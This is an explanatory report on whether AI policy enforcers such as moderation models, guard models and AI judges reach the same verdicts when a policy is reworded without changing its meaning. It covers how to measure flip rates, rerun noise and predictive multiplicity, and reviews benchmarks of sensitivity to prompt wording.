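# Do AI Enforcers Decide the Same Way When a Policy Is Reworded?

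## How AI systems apply a written policy

Online platforms, AI companies and other businesses increasingly give a language model a set of written rules and let it decide whether a post, a request or an action breaks them. In this report, an enforcer is an AI system that does this work, a policy is the set of written rules, and a verdict is the enforcer's decision on a single case. People often reword policies. For example, an engineer might turn a paragraph into bullet points, or a lawyer might move the exceptions to the top. If the new wording keeps every obligation, exception and threshold the same, the verdicts should stay the same too, but whether they do has to be tested.

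*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, gives one hate-speech rule in several styles. A concise version prohibits "content inciting violence or hatred on grounds of race", religion, nationality and other traits. A version meant for human annotators begins "If a message encourages violence or hatred towards someone because of their race", lists much the same traits, and ends by prohibiting such messages. A user might ask a music app for "songs for the day the foreigners next door finally move out". Some moderators would see this as a complaint about neighbours and others as hostility based on nationality, and either verdict seems defensible. It is much harder to defend blocking the request under one version of the rule and allowing it under the other, since neither the request nor the company's intention has changed.

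"Inciting" is arguably a stronger word than "encourages", so the two versions may not be quite the same rule. Small differences in wording often change what a rule means. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, treat "must not" and "is prohibited from" as equivalent, but count a change from "must not" to "should avoid" as a change in how strict the policy is. A good enforcer would give the same verdicts if "must not" became "is prohibited from", but might give different ones if it became "should avoid".

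### Trained classifiers and policy-as-prompt

For most of the history of automated moderation, the wording of a policy could not directly affect a machine's verdicts, because the machine never received the policy text as input. A platform wrote guidelines, human annotators used them to label thousands of examples, and engineers trained a classifier (a model that sorts content into categories) to reproduce the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the items labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If the platform rewords its policy, the classifier's verdicts stay the same until people label new data and engineers retrain it. Palla and colleagues add that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

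Wording still matters somewhat under this arrangement, because annotators read the guidelines and sometimes misread them. But the policy influences the system through many separate labels, and Palla and colleagues argue that this volume smooths out individual misreadings.

The newer arrangement, which the Spotify paper calls "policy-as-prompt", puts the policy text into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input. The model processes the policy and the content together, afresh for every case, so changing the policy only requires editing the text. OpenAI values this speed because it often launches a new model with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. This arrangement also means that verdicts can depend on the policy's wording. Every edit applies at once to every case, even if it was meant to be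 cosmetic, and there is no labelled dataset to average out the quirks of a phrase. It is also hard to check that a prompt conveys what the policy's writers meant, so in practice teams compare the model's verdicts with human labels.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy text. Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of the company's launches. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier over everything and sends only the relevant content to a reasoning model for review under the written policy. In such a pipeline, rewording the policy can change verdicts only on the content that the small classifier passes along.

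Some recent systems fall between the two designs. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested models that accept rules in ordinary language but return a choice from a fixed list or a probability instead of generated text. Their output resembles a classifier's, but the wording of the rules can affect their decisions, as with policy-as-prompt, because the rules are part of the input.

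### Kinds of enforcer

Content moderation is the most familiar use. The enforcer receives a user's post and the platform's rules, then decides whether to keep or remove the post, or names the rule that the post breaks. Human moderators usually work alongside it.

A guard model does similar work on the inputs and outputs of another AI system. *LPG* (2026) describes the dominant type as a lightweight classifier that checks prompts and responses against a list of risk categories. Newer guards, it says, accept a policy in natural language and need no retraining when the policy changes. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a guard of this newer kind for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It handles policies of up to 100 rules and returns the identifiers of the rules that the agent broke. An action such as sending a document can be acceptable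 under one company's policy and violate another's. Changing a single verb in a rule can also legitimately change the decision. In one of their examples, an agent that tries a forbidden operation and gets an error from the tool has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

Many guards receive their policy through the system prompt, the instructions that a deployer gives a model before any user's message. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens what programmers send to AI coding assistants, supplies its entire policy file this way. AdaGuard also puts the policy in the system prompt. It places the record of the agent's behaviour in a separate region marked untrusted, so that the guard treats instructions in that record as evidence and does not follow them.

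Other enforcers apply rules to their own conduct. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request is enforcing a policy, though the user never sees the text. In a method it calls deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains its main reasoning models directly on its safety policies so that they can reason about those policies when a request arrives. This mixes the two designs above, because the model learns the policy during training but from the text as well as from labels. Agents in business settings are simpler. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support agent that has the company's refund policy among its inputs and can look up orders, issue refunds and credits, or escalate to a human. Such an agent's decision is itself an action, such as issuing or withholding a refund.

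Finally, researchers use AI judges to evaluate other AI systems. A judge receives a written policy, usually called a rubric when it is used for grading, and a record of what an agent did. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe or, in other settings, a score. Weng and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks treat these verdicts as ground truth, and that model rankings and deployment decisions are then based on them. A systematic quirk in one judge can distort the reported safety of every system it grades.

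### gpt-oss-safeguard and what its scores mean

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is the clearest example of a model built to apply any policy a developer supplies. Anyone can download it, in versions with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (120b and 20b). It takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and gives a conclusion. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site could use it to find reviews that look fake. It is the public counterpart of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts on policy-labelling tasks.

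According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI provides ready-made policies in prompt form and encourages developers to adapt, extend and translate them, so a single policy may end up in use in many wordings.

The main published test of the two models is in OpenAI's technical report *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an input as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under all of them. The 120b model scored 46.3% on this measure, called "multi-policy accuracy", and the 20b model scored 43.6%. The much larger gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning version of OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.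 The ordinary gpt-oss models, which lack the extra training on policies, scored about 32%.

A score of 46.3% means the model made at least one error on more than half of the inputs, but most of its individual labels may still be correct. If there were ten policies, and the model had an independent 92.6% chance of being right under each, its chance of being right under all ten would be 0.926 to the tenth power, or about 46%. With five policies, an accuracy of about 86% on each would produce the same score. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so outsiders cannot calculate the model's accuracy on single labels. Errors are also probably not independent, because a confusing post may cause errors under several policies at once. If so, accuracy on single labels would be lower than these calculations suggest.

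Other results in the same report make it plausible that single labels are mostly right. On two public datasets, the 120b model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations that the model flags. The data and policies were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Exact-match scoring also produced low numbers in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke, under policies that averaged about 20 rules. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That fell to 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or added conditions, and to 12.9% when the policies used invented terms and concepts instead of familiar ones. The scoring was equally strict throughout, so the fall reflects harder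 policies.

None of these figures measures whether an enforcer decides the same way when a policy is reworded. An enforcer could score 46.3% under two wordings and be right about different posts each time. Palla and colleagues found this pattern in a small experiment at Spotify.

### Why wording can affect a verdict

Before a language model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. The model receives one sequence of tokens containing the policy, the post and the instruction to classify the post. It uses that sequence to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The program running the model then picks one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A verdict of "unsafe" results from one or more of these choices.

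The model combines information from different parts of the text through a mechanism called attention, which assigns weights to earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of the information attached to them. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, one attention step gives the words "refund", "order" and "please" weights of 30.9%, 44.0% and 25.1%. A real model performs this kind of step many times, across thousands of tokens. Replacing a word in the policy changes the numbers that go into these averages, and so does moving a clause, because the model also encodes each token's position.

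Training pushes phrases with similar meanings towards similar internal representations, so paraphrases usually have similar effects, but those effects are not guaranteed to be identical. Suppose that the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe" by 4 on a blatant threat and by 0.1 on the request about the foreigners next door, and that a rewording shifts the difference by 0.3 towards "safe". The model would still judge the threat unsafe, but it would now judge the borderline request safe. These numbers are invented, and real shifts could be larger or smaller. Palla and colleagues note that researchers have linked the effect to attention patterns and to the way models encode position, but that it is still unclear why some prompt structures work better than others.

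### Temperature, and why identical prompts can give different answers

Verdicts can also change when nobody has altered a word. Most systems do not automatically pick the highest-scoring token. They convert the scores into probabilities and draw one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If *z* is a token's score and *T* the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature favours the leading token more heavily. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a support agent choosing its next step in a refund dispute, where the four options have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

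| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so programs simply take the most likely token every time. The same prompt can still produce different answers, even though this rule in theory removes chance. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

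The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix.

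These rounding differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. Of 32,640 next-token choices, 62 changed, all among the 4.3% where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. The exact threshold depends on the number format, and a coarser format produced several times as many changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern in token probabilities, with negligible variation near 0 or 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. If an enforcer gives its verdict as a single token, borderline cases are therefore the most exposed both to rounding and to a small shift from rewording.

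Some enforcers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and any near-tie between possible next tokens can send that reasoning in a different direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy, though different chains of thought can still reach the same verdict. Agents add further variation because the databases and web pages they consult may change between runs.

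A researcher comparing two wordings of a policy needs to know how often verdicts differ when the same prompt runs twice. Without this rate, called the rerun noise, they cannot tell how many of the changed verdicts are due to the new wording.

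## What counts as the same policy, and how changed decisions are measured

Before comparing two wordings, a researcher also has to establish that they state the same policy. Most tests of prompt wording avoid this problem because the correct answer is fixed in advance. For example, the capital of France is Paris however someone phrases the question. Weng and colleagues point out that a policy, by contrast, defines the correct verdict. If a rewording changes what the policy requires, a changed verdict may be correct.

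They treat a verdict as the output of a function with two inputs:

verdict = *J*(π, *x*)

An enforcer *J* takes the text of a policy, π, and a case, *x*, and returns a verdict, *J*(π, *x*). The test keeps *x* fixed and replaces π with a reworded version, π′. The enforcer is invariant if *J*(π, *x*) = *J*(π′, *x*) for every case whenever π and π′ require the same thing.

Verdicts vary from run to run, so deciding the same way means reaching each verdict with the same probability. If an enforcer has a 70% chance of removing a post under one wording, it should have a 70% chance under an equivalent one. Before running their experiments, Weng and colleagues decided that an effect would matter in practice if equivalent rewordings changed more than 5% of verdicts beyond rerun noise.

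Invariance is not the same as accuracy. An enforcer that misreads a policy in the same way under every wording is perfectly invariant.

### Six features of an equivalent rewording

Weng and colleagues had a language model write the rewordings and asked three annotators to compare them with the originals. The annotators rated six features of each pair as preserved, weakened or broken before giving an overall opinion, so that a general impression would not influence those ratings. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators rated all six features as preserved.

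The table gives an invented pair of rules for each feature. In every pair, the second rule changes the feature.

| Feature | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Force of obligation | Users must not post other people's home addresses. | Users should avoid posting other people's home addresses. |
| Scope | Users must not post other people's home addresses. | Users must not post other people's contact details. |
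| Exceptions | Remove graphic violence, except in news reports. | Remove graphic violence, except in news reports and documentaries. |
| Burden of proof | Remove medical advice unless the poster shows that they are a doctor. | Remove medical advice if a moderator shows that the poster is not a doctor. |
| Default rule | If it is unclear whether a threat is a joke, remove it. | If it is unclear whether a threat is a joke, leave it up. |
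| Implied threshold | Remove posts that could cause harm. | Remove posts that are likely to cause serious harm. |

The burden of proof determines who must supply evidence, and the default rule determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The two are easy to confuse, and changing one often changes the other. In the medical example, a post by someone who doesn't mention their qualifications is removed under the original rule but allowed under the changed one.

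Of the rewordings that Weng and colleagues designed to be equivalent, 97% passed at the first attempt, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed. The annotators also rated rewordings designed to change the meaning and judged that 30% of these preserved all six features. The model may have failed to change the meaning in those cases, or the annotators may have missed the change. If they missed it, they may also have missed unintended changes in some of the rewordings they certified as equivalent.

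One of the paper's examples gives some reason to doubt that its rewordings preserve meaning. The original clause is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization," and the reworded version is "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." The new verb seems harmless, but the other substitutions are looser. A home address can be private without being confidential, and a court can authorise a disclosure that the person never consented to. An enforcer that allowed a court-ordered disclosure under the original clause but objected to it under the new one would arguably be applying both correctly. If many of the certified rewordings are this loose, some of the flips the study counts as failures are defensible.

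### Small changes that alter a rule

It is easy to change "must not" to "should avoid" by accident, since both phrases discourage the same behaviour. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) gives such words fixed definitions for internet standards. It defines "MUST NOT" as an absolute prohibition, while "SHOULD NOT" means that there may be valid reasons to do the thing in particular circumstances, after careful thought about the consequences. If an AI agent gives a customer's address to an ambulance crew without asking the customer, it has broken a rule that it "must not" share addresses without permission, but it has probably complied with a rule that it "should avoid" doing so.

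Everyday usage is less strict, and many managers write "should" when they mean "must". Bradner's definitions apply to documents that adopt them, and he recommends a standard sentence for doing so. A similar sentence in a moderation policy would make it easier to tell whether a rewording had changed how binding a rule is.

Even expert review does not always settle whether two wordings state the same policy. *Must, Should, Shall* (Gensler, 2010) describes the rewording of a US civil procedure rule on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts. From 1938 the rule provided that judgment "shall be rendered" if certain conditions were met. In 2007 an advisory committee that included Gensler finished rewriting all the civil rules in modern English. It was supposed to change only the style, and its style guide banned "shall" because drafters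 had used the word in too many senses. The committee chose "should" because it believed that judges had some limited discretion to refuse. Different groups of reviewers checked the new rules for changes in substance in five separate steps before publication. Critics still objected that a party who met the conditions was entitled to judgment, so the right translation was "must". The committee eventually went back to "shall", which returned to the rule in December 2010. Both times, the committee intended no change in what judges could do.

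The experts disagreed about what "shall" had meant, so using any clearer word would have meant choosing one reading over another. Many terms in moderation policies have this problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has a fuzzy boundary. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague because, even if it means emotional harm, it is often unclear whether a particular insult qualifies. Replacing "harmful" with "dangerous" would favour the physical meaning. Replacing it with "damaging" might move the boundary slightly, but nobody could say exactly how far.

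Equivalence is still meaningful. An explicit death threat, for example, is harmful, dangerous and damaging, so an enforcer should give the same verdict whichever of those words the policy uses. Researchers therefore separate clear cases, where informed people agree about what the policy requires, from ambiguous cases, where they disagree. Weng and colleagues make this distinction in ASSEBench, a collection of records of AI agents' behaviour that people labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. They call a record clear if the two labels match. If an equivalent rewording changes the verdict on a clear case, that counts as a measurement failure, but a change on an ambiguous case may reflect real uncertainty.

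### Whether the order of rules carries meaning

Weng and colleagues count moving an exception to the front of a policy as an equivalent rewording. They argue that order does not imply priority and that an enforcer has to apply the whole policy. A lawyer would probably read most policies this way. But other readers may take the first rule as the most important, and some writers put a rule first for that reason. In some technical systems, order determines the outcome. For example, many network firewalls apply only the first rule that matches.

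A harmless reordering is hard to distinguish from a change of emphasis. To illustrate a moved exception, the paper rewrites the clause on private information so that it first allows sharing after verified authorisation, then calls sharing without authorisation a violation. Its example of a change of framing, which Weng and colleagues do not count as equivalent, first describes sharing after verification as appropriate, then describes sharing without it as unsafe. Both versions begin with the acceptable conduct. Weng and colleagues say that the change of framing can tilt borderline cases towards "safe", which would alter the default rule, but it is not obvious why moving the exception to the front would not have the same effect.

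The moved exception also adds permission for authorised sharing. The original clause forbids only unauthorised sharing, and another rule in the same policy might forbid authorised sharing too.

Weng and colleagues accept that moving an exception may make an obligation more prominent, and they repeat part of their analysis without these rewordings. A policy's author can also remove most of the doubt about whether order matters by adding a sentence such as "The order of these rules does not indicate their importance." An enforcer that then changed its verdicts when the rules were reordered would be ignoring part of the policy.

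### The two-sided test

An enforcer that ignored its policy would pass a test made up only of equivalent rewordings. A model that marked every post as safe would never flip a verdict, and neither would one that applied its own idea of harm from training, whatever the policy required. A test therefore also needs threshold shifts, which are deliberate changes in how strict the policy is. These should change some verdicts in a predictable direction.

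*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted this pairing from software engineering for language models. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter and expects the same output. For example, changing the city named in a restaurant review should not affect whether a model classes the review as positive. In a directional expectation test, the tester expects the output to move a certain way, so adding "I would never go back" should not make the model rate the review as more positive. Both tests only compare the two outputs, so nobody needs to know the correct answer for the original input. This is useful in moderation, where expert labels are slow and expensive to produce.

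*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examined image classifiers designed to give the same answer after any small change to an image. Some of the changes they ignored altered what a person would see in the image, so the original answer was now wrong. An enforcer trained only to ignore rewording might likewise keep making the same decisions after "must not" is changed to "should avoid", even though the rule is now weaker.

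For their threshold shifts, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of unsafe behaviour. Sharing user data is unsafe under the strict policy unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient, while under the lenient policy it is unsafe when there is clear evidence that the user did not authorise the recipient, or when the disclosure causes significant harm. If a shopping agent sends a customer's address to a courier the customer never named, the verdict should be "unsafe" under the strict policy and probably "safe" under the lenient one. No case should move from "safe" to "unsafe" when the policy becomes more lenient.

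Moving in the right direction is a fairly easy test to pass. The strict policy also tells the enforcer to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one to lean towards "safe". An enforcer could follow those instructions and largely ignore the rest of the policy.

The number of changed verdicts matters too. Weng and colleagues say it should be proportional to the shift, but they give no formula. Human labels offer a rough guide, since the strict and lenient labels differed on only about 10% of ASSEBench records. An enforcer that changed its verdict on half of the records would be changing far more verdicts than people did, although the people did not use exactly the same policies.

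### Flip rates and rerun noise

A flip is a different verdict on the same case after someone has changed the policy text. Four measures describe how often flips happen and which way they go:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | cases with different verdicts under the two policy texts ÷ all cases |
| Rerun noise | pairs of identical runs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs of identical runs |
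| Excess flip rate | flip rate − rerun noise |
| Directional ratio | flips in the expected direction ÷ all flips, after a threshold shift |

Weng and colleagues estimate rerun noise by running the original prompt three times at temperature zero, which gives three pairs of runs for each case. If the verdicts are "unsafe", "unsafe" and "safe", two of the three pairs differ, so the case contributes two-thirds to the total.

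Suppose a platform runs its enforcer twice on 1,000 posts with the same policy, and 50 verdicts differ, so rerun noise is 5%. The platform then rewords the policy without changing its meaning, and 90 verdicts differ from the first run. The flip rate is 9% and the excess flip rate is 4 percentage points. The new wording therefore accounts for roughly 40 of the 90 flips, but it is impossible to tell which 40 from these figures.

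Later the platform deliberately relaxes the policy, and 120 verdicts change, 114 of them from "remove" to "keep". The directional ratio is 114 ÷ 120, or 0.95. If flips went equally in both directions, it would be 0.5. An enforcer that changed only one verdict, in the right direction, would have a perfect ratio of 1, so the ratio means little without the flip rate.

The excess flip rate can be negative even when the rewording has an effect. Suppose an enforcer removes a borderline post 70% of the time under the original wording and 90% of the time under the new one. Two runs of the original disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. A run of the original and a run of the new version disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. The excess is therefore −8 points, although the rewording raised the chance of removal by 20 points.

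This happens because the new wording makes the enforcer more decisive, and the calculation subtracts only the noise of the original. Subtracting the average noise of the two wordings solves the problem. The new wording has noise of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the average is 30% and the excess is 4 points. In general, if the two chances of removal are *p* and *q*, this excess is (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the wording makes no difference to the chance of removal.

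Weng and colleagues measure noise only under the original wording, so their figures may understate the effect of rewordings that make an enforcer's verdicts more consistent between runs and overstate the effect of those that make them less consistent. Their reference verdict for each case is the majority of the three original runs, which varies less than a single run. If an enforcer removes a post 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. Subtracting the full rerun noise from a comparison with the majority would therefore slightly understate the excess.

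### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose 45 of the 90 flips in the example go from "keep" to "remove" and the other 45 go from "remove" to "keep". The platform removes the same number of posts as before, so anyone who monitors only the removal rate won't notice the change. But if each post has a different author, 90 people have received a different decision.

Accuracy can also stay the same when verdicts flip. When only two verdicts are possible, every flip either corrects an error or creates one, and equal numbers of each cancel out. An enforcer that is 90% accurate under both wordings makes 100 errors per 1,000 posts under each. If the errors fall on the same posts, no verdicts flip, but if they fall on entirely different posts, 200 do. This is one reason to measure flips directly. Weng and colleagues add that flips can be counted without ground-truth labels, which may be wrong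 on ambiguous cases. However, a flip rate doesn't show which wording produced better verdicts.

Machine-learning researchers call this pattern predictive multiplicity, meaning that several models are about equally accurate but make different predictions about individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) gives the example of models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One model was almost as accurate as the best one but made the opposite prediction from it for 17% of people. Across all the models that were this close in accuracy, 44% of people received conflicting predictions.

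Gomez, Machado and colleagues found the same thing in classifiers of toxic posts (*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, 2024). They trained one classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. On 34% of test posts, at least two of these versions gave opposite verdicts. Two versions chosen at random disagreed on about 8% of posts. For a second classifier, with 16 versions, the figures were 24% and 7%.

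The 8% figure estimates the share of verdicts that would change if a platform replaced one version with another, so it is comparable to the flip rate after a single rewording. The 34% figure includes every post on which any two versions disagreed, and it can only rise as researchers add versions. Studies of wording can count changes in the same two ways. A study that calls a case unstable if any of ten rewordings changes the verdict will usually report a much higher rate than a study that compares two wordings, even if the enforcers are equally stable.

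In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) count changed answers in the "any" way. They tested language models on multiple-choice medical questions from Med-HALT and varied the structure of the prompt, for example by shuffling the answer options. Accuracy varied by less than 0.5%, but more than half of the questions received different answers under different prompts. Accuracy was only about 25–30%, so the models were probably guessing on many questions. They could also switch from one wrong answer to another, which is impossible when the only verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe". A competent enforcer should therefore be much more stable than these figures suggest.

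The Spotify experiment by Palla and colleagues tests the question more directly because it varied the wording of a moderation policy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted 2,115 playlist requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". Its average accuracy was 78.90% under a version with altered punctuation and 78.97% under a concise version, but it classified some requests differently depending on the version. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the comparison does not account for how much the model's answers vary when the same prompt is rerun.

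Accuracy limits how much enforcers can disagree. Two enforcers that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases. The published model that Gomez and colleagues used as their reference was 58% to 68% accurate on three of their four main datasets, some of which researchers had built to be difficult. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that in medical tasks, models with higher capacity were more accurate and showed less predictive multiplicity. The 34% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current enforcers would do. Gomez and colleagues' classifiers disagreed more about posts that had divided human annotators, but difficulty doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the classifiers also disagreed about posts on which the annotators had been unanimous.

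Gomez and colleagues argue that a wrongful removal is just as serious even if the same change of model corrected an error elsewhere. They compare the classifier to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin, which is unfair even when the verdict is right. Other researchers they cite see multiplicity as an opportunity, because a developer can choose the fairest or most easily explained of several equally accurate models. A platform could choose among equivalent wordings in the same way, but only after measuring how the resulting decisions differ.

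Such measurements need to cover particular groups as well as the total. In the second set of classifiers that Gomez and colleagues trained, conflicting verdicts were more than twice as common on racist posts as on posts attacking women or men. A rewording could likewise leave the overall removal rate unchanged even if most of the changed decisions involved posts about one group.

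## General benchmarks of sensitivity to prompt wording

Most measurements of how wording affects language models come from ordinary tasks such as quiz questions, school mathematics and text classification. These tests are easy to run because the answer key stays the same however researchers phrase the prompt. Some studies reword the instructions, which correspond to the policy in an enforcer's prompt. Others reword the question, which is closer to rewording the post the enforcer judges.

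### Early tests of formatting and instructions

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of prompts but not the words. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent layouts for a prompt made of labelled fields. For example, "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE:", or Roman numerals might replace the letters beside the answer options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten layouts and measured the spread in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Spreads were also large for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions.

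Their search tool, FormatSpread, tests layouts on small batches of examples and runs more batches on those that seem likely to be the best or worst. They used it to test 320 layouts on GPT-3.5 and found a median spread of 6.4 points. This spread is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical edit.

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) generated about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks, totaling 6.5 million test items. One task was to write a word without a given letter. Flan-T5-XL, a Google model, succeeded 19% of the time when the instruction used "excludes" and 81% when it used "lacks". The same change lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's success rate from 54% to 12%. On 15 of the 25 tasks in the main ranking analysis, at least one pair of equivalent instructions produced mostly opposite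 rankings of the models.

### Brittlebench

All of those models are now obsolete. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the prompts in four ways. Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "of". Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional appeal. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o rewrote each question with new vocabulary, with new syntax or without restrictions. An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the word-level changes most likely to damage a question and found only five that had lost necessary information.

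The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged across the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
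| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, comes from the bottom row. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when five quotation marks were added at each end of the prompt, a change few people would make to a policy. Paraphrasing is the closest of the four changes to an equivalent rewording, and seven of the eight models lost no more than about one point from it. Two of those seven, the Llama 3.1 models, gained two or three points, possibly because GPT-4o's paraphrases used more standard language. GPT-5 lost more, but its loss differed greatly between benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

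To capture changes in individual answers, which these averages can hide, Romanou and colleagues score each answer as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

The first part is large if some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. The second is large if the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The "brittleness score" is the second part divided by the total.

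Suppose a model answers ten questions, each in many versions. It always gets six right, always gets two wrong, and gets the other two right in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Each of the two unstable questions has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the other eight have none, so the average across all ten is 0.05. The brittleness score is 0.05 ÷ 0.21, or 24%.

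The score was roughly half for most of the study's open-weight models, which anyone can download, and above 25% for the two commercial models. The score can be half even when far fewer than half of the answers change. If a model always gets 98 of 100 questions right and gets the other two right half of the time, its score is 51%, because there is little other variance. At 80% accuracy, a score of half would mean that two randomly chosen versions of a question differ in correctness about 16% of the time.

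Even this would overstate the effect of paraphrasing, because the score covers all four kinds of change, including the typos and the quotation marks. Each version also ran only once, so the score includes rerun noise. Romanou and colleagues therefore call it an upper bound.

### Whether rigid scoring creates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A program that looks for an exact string can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Another common method picks the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of having the model write an answer. Sclar and colleagues mainly used this second method, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching for many of their tasks.

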